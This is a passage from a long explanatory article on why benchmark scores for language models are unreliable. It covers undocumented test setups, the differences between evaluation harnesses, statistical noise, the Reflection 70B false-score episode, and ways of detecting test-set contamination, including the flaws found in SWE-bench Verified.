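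Developers reran every competing model for only eight of these reports and copied at least some scores for 22. Of those eight, only the report on the Mistral 7B model also included an outside evaluation. Nine reports were coded as not stating whether the developers reran the competing models or copied their scores, so readers cannot tell where the comparison figures came from.

Copying a competing model's score can be legitimate, and sometimes developers have to because they can't access the model. But a copied score may come from a test that used a different prompt or grader, so readers need to know which scores were copied. Türkoğlu therefore asks developers to rerun competing models where they can and to label the scores they copied, which takes almost no effort.

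Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports independently and had to support every answer with an exact quotation and a page number. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the report, but it could not check whether the model had interpreted the passage correctly. If the program failed to find a quotation, the answer defaulted to the lowest category, which could make reports look less informative than they are. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The first two models agreed about reruns in 85% of the reports, about copied scores in 82% and about third-party tests in 93%, though both could also make the same mistake. The finding that full reruns are not the normal practice would change only if the coders were wrong about a dozen or more reports.

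Only two of the 40 reports in the study described the training data well enough for someone else to assemble the same mixture. This is the study's least certain count, because the two coders often disagreed about what was sufficient. Without such a description, outsiders cannot directly check the training data for contamination by test questions. The study has no data on whether reports gave the temperature or length limit used in testing, so it cannot be used to settle the question about the 180 pairs.

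### What a gap says about the score

Missing information is weak evidence that a particular score is wrong, because almost every score lacks some. Suppose that one score in ten is seriously wrong and, as an extreme case, that every wrong score has a gap in its documentation. Since 96.5% of all results have gaps, the chance that a score with a gap is wrong would be 0.10 divided by 0.965, or about 10.4%, barely more than the 10% for all scores. In its guide, the EvalEval Coalition warns against treating a missing value as a low score.

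Missing test settings are more informative when the developer usually publishes them. If a developer gives full settings for nine benchmarks but none for the tenth, and its model beats every competitor on that one, a reader has good reason to ask why. The same omission means much less from a hobbyist who never describes any test.

Complete documentation does not prove that a score is right either. A developer can describe its settings accurately and still grade answers incorrectly or test a model that was trained on the questions. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a thoroughly completed card as evidence of a good evaluation.

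When these details are missing, readers can't interpret a score as precisely. LLaMA 65B's MMLU score varied so much with the harness that an MMLU score reported without its harness may be accurate and still be useless for choosing between two models five points apart.

Gaps in the published test setup also make a score hard to disprove. An outsider with access to the model can try several plausible settings, and if one of them reproduces the published figure, the score gains some support. If none does, the developer can say that it used a different prompt or allowed longer answers, and nobody can show otherwise. An honest developer has a similar problem, because it cannot easily show that a critic ran the wrong test unless it described the right one beforehand.

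## What happens when someone else reruns the test

When an outsider reruns a developer's test and gets a lower score, the cause may be the setup, chance, a fault in the copy of the model or a false claim. Kadasi and colleagues, in the study of sentiment models discussed earlier, blamed the developers, writing in their abstract that about 88% overstate their models' performance. But their experiment didn't measure overstatement, so the figure doesn't show that scores on model hubs are usually too high.

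### The claim that 88% of developers overstate their scores

Since almost none of the cards identified the test data, Kadasi and colleagues ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. They compared the resulting F1 scores with those on the cards. F1 combines how often a model is right when it assigns a label with the share of texts deserving that label that it finds. About 88% of the models scored lower than their cards reported.

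A classifier usually does worse on text unlike the text its developer used. If a developer reports 0.85 on hotel reviews and the model later gets 0.70 on tweets, the developer has not overstated anything. The drop is useful to anyone classifying tweets, but it shows how well the model performs on new data, not whether the model card was accurate. The body of the paper first makes the milder suggestion that many developers don't test their models on varied kinds of text, but then repeats the claim that 88% of them overstated their scores.

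The paper's example of a popular model that performs poorly is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on the easier tweets, which are in English. The researchers also found that 23% of the models had output labels such as "LABEL_0" with nothing to show which sentiment they stood for. A tester who guesses the order wrongly will give an accurate model a very low score.

However, the researchers tested models on each full dataset, including the part meant for training, so a model trained on that dataset had already seen many of the texts. That would raise its score in the rerun and hide some overstatement in the developer's reported score.

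The 88% also applies to far fewer than 500 models. About 60% had no score on their cards, which leaves about 200. The researchers then excluded another 10% that did not report the right version of F1 and about 4% that failed to run. We can infer from these exclusions that about 130 models remained if the percentages refer to all 500, or about 172 if they refer to the 200 with scores. The models that scored lower than their cards reported therefore make up between 23% and 30% of the original sample.

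In a further test on 1,000 Reddit comments, the average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the model cards. Kadasi and colleagues suggest that the informal, often political comments differed from the models' training text. The people who labelled the comments also agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well any model could do.

Developers stated that they had trained about 55 of the 500 models on one of the three datasets. Rerunning the ones that have a published score on the matching test set would come much closer to testing the claim.

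### The MMLU dispute of 2023

The same model can get different scores on the same questions when someone else runs the test. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper, with a gap of almost 15 points for the largest model, LLaMA 65B. A post in the leaderboard's forum, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, attributed the low scores to a fault in how the evaluation harness split text into tokens and estimated that a newer version would add around five points on average.

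Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran the same models through three programs. The first was the original code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, which Meta had adapted for its paper. The second was Stanford's HELM, and the third was EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

The prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the question's subject, which the Harness omitted. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the Harness put "Choices:" before the options. All three gave the model five solved examples before the test question.

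The programs also had different ways of deciding what the model had answered. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code looked only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM took the most probable token of all, so if the model preferred to begin with some other word, it got no point even if the correct letter was the most probable of the four. The Harness ignored the bare letters and calculated the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter followed by its text. To do this it added up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

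log P(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

Every term is negative or zero, so long answers tend to lose to short ones unless the program divides by the number of tokens. The results, in per cent, included these:

| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
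| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

No fixed correction converts one program's scores into another's. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower with the Harness than with the other programs, LLaMA 7B scored nearly the same, and GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 7 points higher. The other programs had placed GPT-NeoX-20B barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking also changed, since LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 7.8 points with the original code but lost to it by 3.9 with the Harness.

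The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other on all eight models compared. This suggests that scoring whole answers caused most of the gap, although Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately.

Meta's figure was correct for the method Meta used. Volunteers rewrote the Harness's version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face ran all the models again. Hugging Face did not think the original method was clearly the best. Restricting the model to four letters gives it a hint that may help weaker models too much, and the companies behind closed models don't always let outsiders see the probabilities the method needs.

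*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposal for keeping full records of test runs, lists the LLaMA case among 22 discrepancies in how testers count success. Another is a 15.6-point gap between two results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test. Complete records of both runs are public, so outsiders can look for the cause without paying for new runs.

### Where a test setup changes the score

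Newer models often write at length before they answer, which gives a testing program more chances to go wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They treat a score as the result of five steps, each of which works on the output of the one before:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

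D is the set of questions, P turns them into prompts, I gets answers from the model m, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the scores into one number. The audit found 15 kinds of failure across the five steps.

The prompt template for the CyberMetric benchmark contained a placeholder showing where the answer should go. Of the ten models, one copied the placeholder, another continued writing the instructions, and two mostly returned nothing. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

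Prompt wording matters less for strong models on simple tests. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and found that each used different prompt wording. Their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1, and even OpenAI's two programs had different defaults. But changes like these made no statistically significant difference to gpt-oss's scores.

The settings for generating answers caused some of the largest errors in the cybersecurity audit. The RedSage-Bench benchmark cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it was cut off before it could answer. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark, SecEval, allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The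 program marked the error messages as answers, and a few happened to contain the right letter, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Even when a setup is published, the software may not use it. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released program in effect always picks the most probable token. For the specialist model Primus-Merged, switching between the two changed the score by 40 points and changed whether 274 of the 500 answers were right.

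Next, the program has to find the answer in what the model wrote. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the key and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right answer. Testers can count answers the program can't read as wrong or leave them out. On one task in the benchmark CTI-Bench, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The official rule left out the other 998, so the model scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%, and the researchers' own setup gave 70.9%.

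The method of scoring answers, which differed between the MMLU programs in 2023, still affects results. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the program read its written answers and 86.6% when it compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 scored higher with written answers, at 85.9% against 59.2%.

When answers can't be checked against a short answer key, the result also depends on how they are graded. Security researchers, for example, use several names for the same group of hackers, as with APT28 and Fancy Bear. Grading rules that gave different amounts of credit for other names or related groups led to scores up to 70 points apart. In customer service tests, a second model may play the customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a developer's report on an open training recipe, found that changing only that model moved a Tau2-Bench score by up to 23.7 points. Two other developers' reports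 did not name the model that played the customer.

Most of these figures are worst cases, and the typical effect was often small. Changing how answers were matched shifted scores by a median of 1.3 points among the models it affected. The median effect of switching between probabilities and written answers was 2.8 points. The biggest errors are also easy to spot, since 0.3% on a multiple-choice test is far worse than guessing. A score that is off by five points looks plausible and can still change which of two close models comes first.

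To see how far the rankings depended on setup, Berriche and colleagues tested all ten models with the same setup wherever the benchmarks allowed it. Nine models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the computer security questions from MMLU, all four models built specially for cybersecurity fell three to seven places. To check whether a lucky selection of questions could explain the moves, the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The researchers describe their setup as a diagnostic tool, and the new order isn't necessarily the right one, because the setup uses a language model as the judge and involves other debatable choices.

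A careful outsider would still have had to guess much of the original setup, because the documentation was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings (nine for each benchmark). Even an exact rerun would repeat any errors in the official answer key. The researchers picked out questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automated check of 998 of them confirmed that the key was wrong for 238.

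### Three government institutes test one model

Official testers get different scores too. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results. The institutes chose public benchmarks to learn about joint testing, not about this model in particular.

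On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American, British and Singaporean teams all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the American team and 94.8% for the British team. The teams met weekly, exchanged code and logs, and read through the model's answers together. They traced the difference to how their programs extracted the answers and how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

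If Singapore had worked alone and Meta had published a score of about 96%, Meta would have seemed to be exaggerating by six points. The teams found the mistake only because they could see each other's code and the individual answers, which outsiders checking a score on a hub often can't.

The second disagreement came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the British team gave basic instructions with no examples and measured an F1 of 73.3%. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5%. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving the prompt and got 82.7%. The lowest figure shows what an ordinary user might get, and the highest shows more of what the model can do. The institutes did not recommend a single figure and found it more informative to report the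 range of results across prompting strategies.

### How large a difference chance can produce

The usual measure of a score's uncertainty is its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the standard reference on applying it to language models. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from 74% to 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The American and British institutes reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points for GSM8K, which match the formula's results for its 1,319 questions.

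The formula combines two kinds of luck, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates. The benchmark's creators might have picked other, similar questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run. Only the second kind of luck matters when someone reruns a test, because both testers use the same questions.

Run-to-run noise depends on how consistent the model is. If question i has a probability pᵢ of getting a correct answer, the standard error on a fixed set of questions is

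√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ))/n

Suppose a model always gets the same 158 of the 198 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its run-to-run standard error is zero, so even a small change in its 80% score would need an explanation. Now suppose another model always gets half of the questions right and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. It also averages 80%, but its run-to-run standard error is 2.5 points. The choice of questions contributes another 1.4 points, and the two combine (as the square root of the sum of their squares) to the same 2.8 points as before.

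Averaging over several runs reduces only the run-to-run variation. After eight runs, that variation falls from 2.5 points to 0.9, while the 1.4 points from the choice of questions remain. A developer who averages many runs can therefore publish a very repeatable score that is still only a rough estimate of how the model would do on new questions.

If the developer and an outsider each run the second model once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points (2.5 × √2). The scores will differ by more than five points about 15% of the time, even if both follow the same instructions exactly. Epoch AI saw similar variation in practice. Its gpt-oss scores varied over a range of about six points even with a single implementation, about the same as across prompts and temperatures.

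A tester comparing two models should look at the difference in their scores on each question instead of treating the two averages as unrelated. Both models usually find the same questions hard, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that the standard error on a benchmark of 164 questions was about 4 points with this pairing alone, and that averaging over repeated answers as well cut it to between 1 and 2 points.

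The simple formula often understates the uncertainty in a score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual confidence intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, Gemma-4's score of two out of two would have a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to answer every question correctly. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but several may concern the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get them wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

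### How often published scores disagree

The broadest count of disagreements comes from the Evaluation Cards database, for which Reuel and colleagues give two figures that seem to conflict. Results disagreed markedly in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that had results from more than one party, but in 51.9% (94 of 181) of what they call multi-organisation metric groups.

The two percentages have different denominators. The database had results from more than one party for 1.8% of its 49,865 pairs, or about 900, and 7.2% of those is about 65. However, results count as a group only if two or more organisations scored the same model on the same part of the benchmark with the same metric. If one organisation published only an overall score and another only an algebra score, nobody can tell whether they disagree.

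The 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs, so at least 700 or so pairs probably had no comparable scores. Those pairs count as agreement in the 7.2% figure only because there was nothing to contradict them. Of the pairs that could be compared, at least 36% (65 out of 181) disagreed on some metric. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores differ, though it rests on a small set of results.

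Reuel and colleagues count a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points for a percentage and 0.45 for a rating from 1 to 10. They apply this threshold to every benchmark, regardless of how many questions it has. A difference of two answers exceeds it on a 30-question test, while a three-point gap on a 10,000-question test would not count, even though it would be far too large to be due to chance. The gap also tends to grow with the number of organisations that report a score, because there are more chances for an unusually high or low result.

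Some of the gaps between reported scores are too wide to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

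Neither percentage measures how often developers exaggerate, because many of the disagreements may be between two outside testers, and Reuel and colleagues do not report whether developers' scores tended to be higher than outsiders'. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that developers' scores matched outsiders'.

### Reflection 70B

Outside tests exposed false scores in one well-known case. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B, a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and called it the world's top open-source model. Its announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis then found Reflection 70B no better than the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B.

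The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer blamed the upload. He said the files on Hugging Face were a mix of several models and that the version on the company's own servers did better. He gave selected testers private access to that version. Artificial Analysis got better results from it but could not confirm which model was answering. When Shumer uploaded new files, they did significantly worse than the private version. Users also found signs that the company's service sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

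A Hugging Face employee with the username clem proposed a change titled *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*, which would delete the sentence about the world's top open-source model from the card. Shumer accepted the change.

About a month after the release, Sahil Chaudhary published a post-mortem. Chaudhary founded Glaive, which had supplied the training data and in which Shumer had invested. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the original and revised scores, in per cent:

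| Benchmark | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval | 90.13 | 87.63 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 89.02 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled replies from an outside service and inflated some of the scores, including MATH and GSM8K. Chaudhary also reported in the post-mortem that the training data did not overlap significantly with the tests, and released the model's weights, the training data, and the code for training and evaluation.

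Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic had worked to host the model, objected that at least four had changed. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems, so the fall from 91% to 89.02% amounts to about three problems and could easily be chance. The 2.5-point fall on IFEval, a test of following instructions, could be too. The fall of almost nine points on MATH is unlikely to be chance, since even a 500-problem version of that test has a standard error of only about two points. So Chaudhary's count is reasonable, but the two scores that failed to reproduce were badly wrong.

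A bug like this is an honest mistake, though more testing before the release might have caught it. The bug does not explain why the public files did so much worse than the private version. Chaudhary denied that the service had ever used Claude, but conceded that some of the strange behaviour users had reported was reproducible. One sceptic on Reddit pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved the same way. Anyone can now test the files that Chaudhary released in October, but testing them cannot establish which model answered Artificial Analysis's questions in September.

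## Scores raised by test questions in the training data

Rerunning the benchmarks showed that the figures for Reflection 70B were false, but a rerun can't detect contamination because it can produce the same inflated score. To find it, evaluators have to search the training data, test the model on new questions, or look for signs that it memorized the old ones.

### How test questions get into training data

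The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through a web crawl. Developers collect text from sites such as GitHub, where people post benchmark questions with their solutions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people soon copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets, so a developer who excludes the original file can still collect a copy.

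Keeping test questions private doesn't help if they were written from public material. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may recall the answers without having seen the test. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, raises the same problem with tests in which a model continues a passage from WikiHow, since web crawls probably include many WikiHow pages.

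Training data can also contain reworded copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job.

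Synthetic data, written by other models, may pass on solutions to test questions even when the questions are absent. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspect that this happened with Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model trained using synthetic solution steps.

Some developers deliberately train on tests and say so. Gaperon's developers added whole test sets late in training, which substantially affected the scores. On the Hub, UDKai_Garrulus's developer writes in the model card that they "intentionally contaminated" the model with a slightly modified version of Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The training took a few minutes on one graphics processor. According to the card, Garrulus then became the first seven-billion-parameter model to score above 75% on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

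Developers can build a new model by fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, or by merging, which combines the weights of several models without any training. If any of the original models is contaminated, the new one may be too, even if its developer never trained on test questions.

Angulo and colleagues also count answers that an agent finds during the test, for instance in a software project's version history. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the training data, and only a record of that run can reveal it.

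### Searching the training data for matching text

The oldest check breaks each test question into short sequences and looks for them in the training data. GPT-3's developers searched for matching runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for matching strings of 50 characters. This check can provide very strong evidence when the training data is available. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. Olmo's developers had filtered their data to remove test questions and reported results on ZebraLogic. They have since corrected the error.

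Filters of this kind miss nearly all reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. A match can also be harmless. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) mentions SQuAD, whose reading passages come from Wikipedia, so any model trained on Wikipedia will produce matches even if it has never seen the questions.

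Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for test questions, because few developers publish that data. Instead, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and assumed that models had trained on any test question found there. This assumption may be wrong for a given model, because its developer may have filtered the archive.

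Spiesberger and colleagues further trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in a test, then measured its score on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in the corpus were reworded copies. When they trained models on MuSR copies at that rate, scores on MuSR questions without a copy still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no MuSR copies in Olmo's own data, so the experiment doesn't measure how inflated Olmo 3's published scores are.

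The gains could reflect ordinary learning, since flattening a list is a standard exercise and a programmer who has practised it has gained a real skill. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that a general skill should carry over to related tests, and the gains mostly did not. Their comparison tests were weak, though. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the test paired with MuSR, and the test paired with the logic puzzles asks about science.

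### Writing a new test of equal difficulty

Outsiders who can't see the training data can write new questions and compare the scores. The best-known early case is GSM1k, for which the company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Zhang and colleagues ran 63 models on both tests with the same setup. Five of the results, in per cent, were:

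| Model | GSM8K (old) | GSM1k (new) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |

Math-Shepherd scored 7.2 points lower on the new test than on the old one, a difference of about 87 questions out of 1,205. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Math-Shepherd beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on the old test but lost to it by 7 on the new one.

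Harder new problems could also explain the fall in scores, so Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test. On average, these people solved 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the new test is harder. In another check, people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

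The other models' scores are a better check on whether the new test was harder. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about as well as Math-Shepherd on the old test. Harder questions should have lowered their scores too, but both improved on the new test. If the new test was easier by the amount Claude 3 Opus gained, Math-Shepherd's old score was about 9.4 points too high.

The paper's figures show that the scores of 17 of the 63 models fell by more than two standard errors. Many of these models belonged to the Phi, Xwin and Llama families. The leading models of the time showed no clear fall. Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if some of them leaked into its training data. They consider more careful data filtering a less likely explanation, because Mistral Large held steady while Mistral's smaller models tended to fall, and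 Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data only for its largest model.

A fall doesn't prove contamination either. A model that has memorised a text should assign it a high probability, but the correlation between the probability models assigned to GSM8K's text and the size of their fall was only 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the link stronger.) Math-Shepherd itself assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, although their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the test questions, by training on very similar problems or keeping whichever version of a model does best on the test.

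Models whose scores fell on new problems were doing more than repeating memorized answers. Phi-2's score dropped from 56.6%, but it still solved 50.4% of the problems it could not have seen.

Writing a new test is expensive, and GSM1k cost about $180,000. A new test can also leak into training data, which is one reason to keep test questions hidden.

### Testing for the published order

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs neither the training data nor new questions. If the examples in a benchmark file are in random order, a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, except by chance. A model that has memorised the file may assign the published order a higher probability.

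The tester splits the file into blocks, 50 in their experiments, and calculates for each block:

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

If the average of s is above zero by more than chance would explain, the model has probably trained on the file. This method is attractive because its threshold limits the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, it should wrongly flag only about 5% of uncontaminated models.

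Oren and colleagues measured what the test can detect by planting test sets in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. When a set appeared ten times, the model's preference for the original question order was so strong that the probability of it arising by chance was less than one in a billion. The test missed sets that appeared only once and became reliable at about four copies. It also misses reworded questions and files shuffled before training, and it needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

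Oren and colleagues then tested well-known open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread word-for-word contamination. The strongest sign was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and it was borderline given how many tests they had run. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except the base version of Gemma.

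The multilingual files may have been in more training data. But the test also gives false alarms if a file was never in random order, for example because its questions are numbered or grouped by topic. Oren and colleagues had to drop 14 of MMLU's 57 parts because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them.

### Asking a model to finish a question

Another approach is to show a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, testing Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as published and then solved it.

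When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

Qwen2.5 is probably good at mathematics, and Wu and colleagues say that it did better than Llama on new problems too. But skill at mathematics doesn't enable a model to guess the exact wording of half a question. The newer test's difficulty can't explain the contrast either, because the model only had to reproduce the text, not solve the problems.

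Wu and colleagues' second argument is weaker. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score rose during further training even when they rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 can't have come from mathematical skill. However, long sums with random numbers are quite unlike competition problems, and the training on them gave partial credit for close answers. The completions are better evidence of contamination, though they don't show how much of Qwen2.5's score came from memory.

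Models can sometimes complete test questions they haven't seen because some endings are easy to guess, so testers need a comparison model or a newer test. AIME 2025 was held after Qwen2.5's release, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of its 30 problems exactly when shown the first 80% of each, and Llama completed 3. Fixed thresholds are also a problem, because a small difference can decide whether a model counts as contaminated. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used a related guessing test and counted any model with a text similarity above 0.4 as contaminated, including Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 0.41 on MMLU.

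A model may also have learned from a question without being able to recite it, and chat models often don't continue a text. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tried to audit leading commercial models by having them continue passages, but without context, two Claude models replied as an assistant instead of continuing the passage 93% of the time, so the results for those two were unreliable.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that a contaminated model's score can look ordinary, because a clean model trained on more data can score higher. One model was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, and another on a similar amount of data that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3%, almost 11 points more than the clean one. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

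### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test it had helped make standard, and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults that make each other worse.

The first is contamination. The tasks and their solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix for each task and had it question three models for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the fix or details of the original text for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's identification number.

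The second fault is in the grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the hidden checks rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that did not appear in the task. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

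Models that have memorized the original fix have an advantage on these tasks because they can supply details missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced an option that the hidden checks required. Such knowledge is useful to a programmer, but the test is meant to measure whether a model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before.

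OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorization from the models' scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. Since only about 70% are sound, it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of those have checks so lax that incomplete fixes pass, so a model could pass them without having memorized the answers.

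### Flagged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

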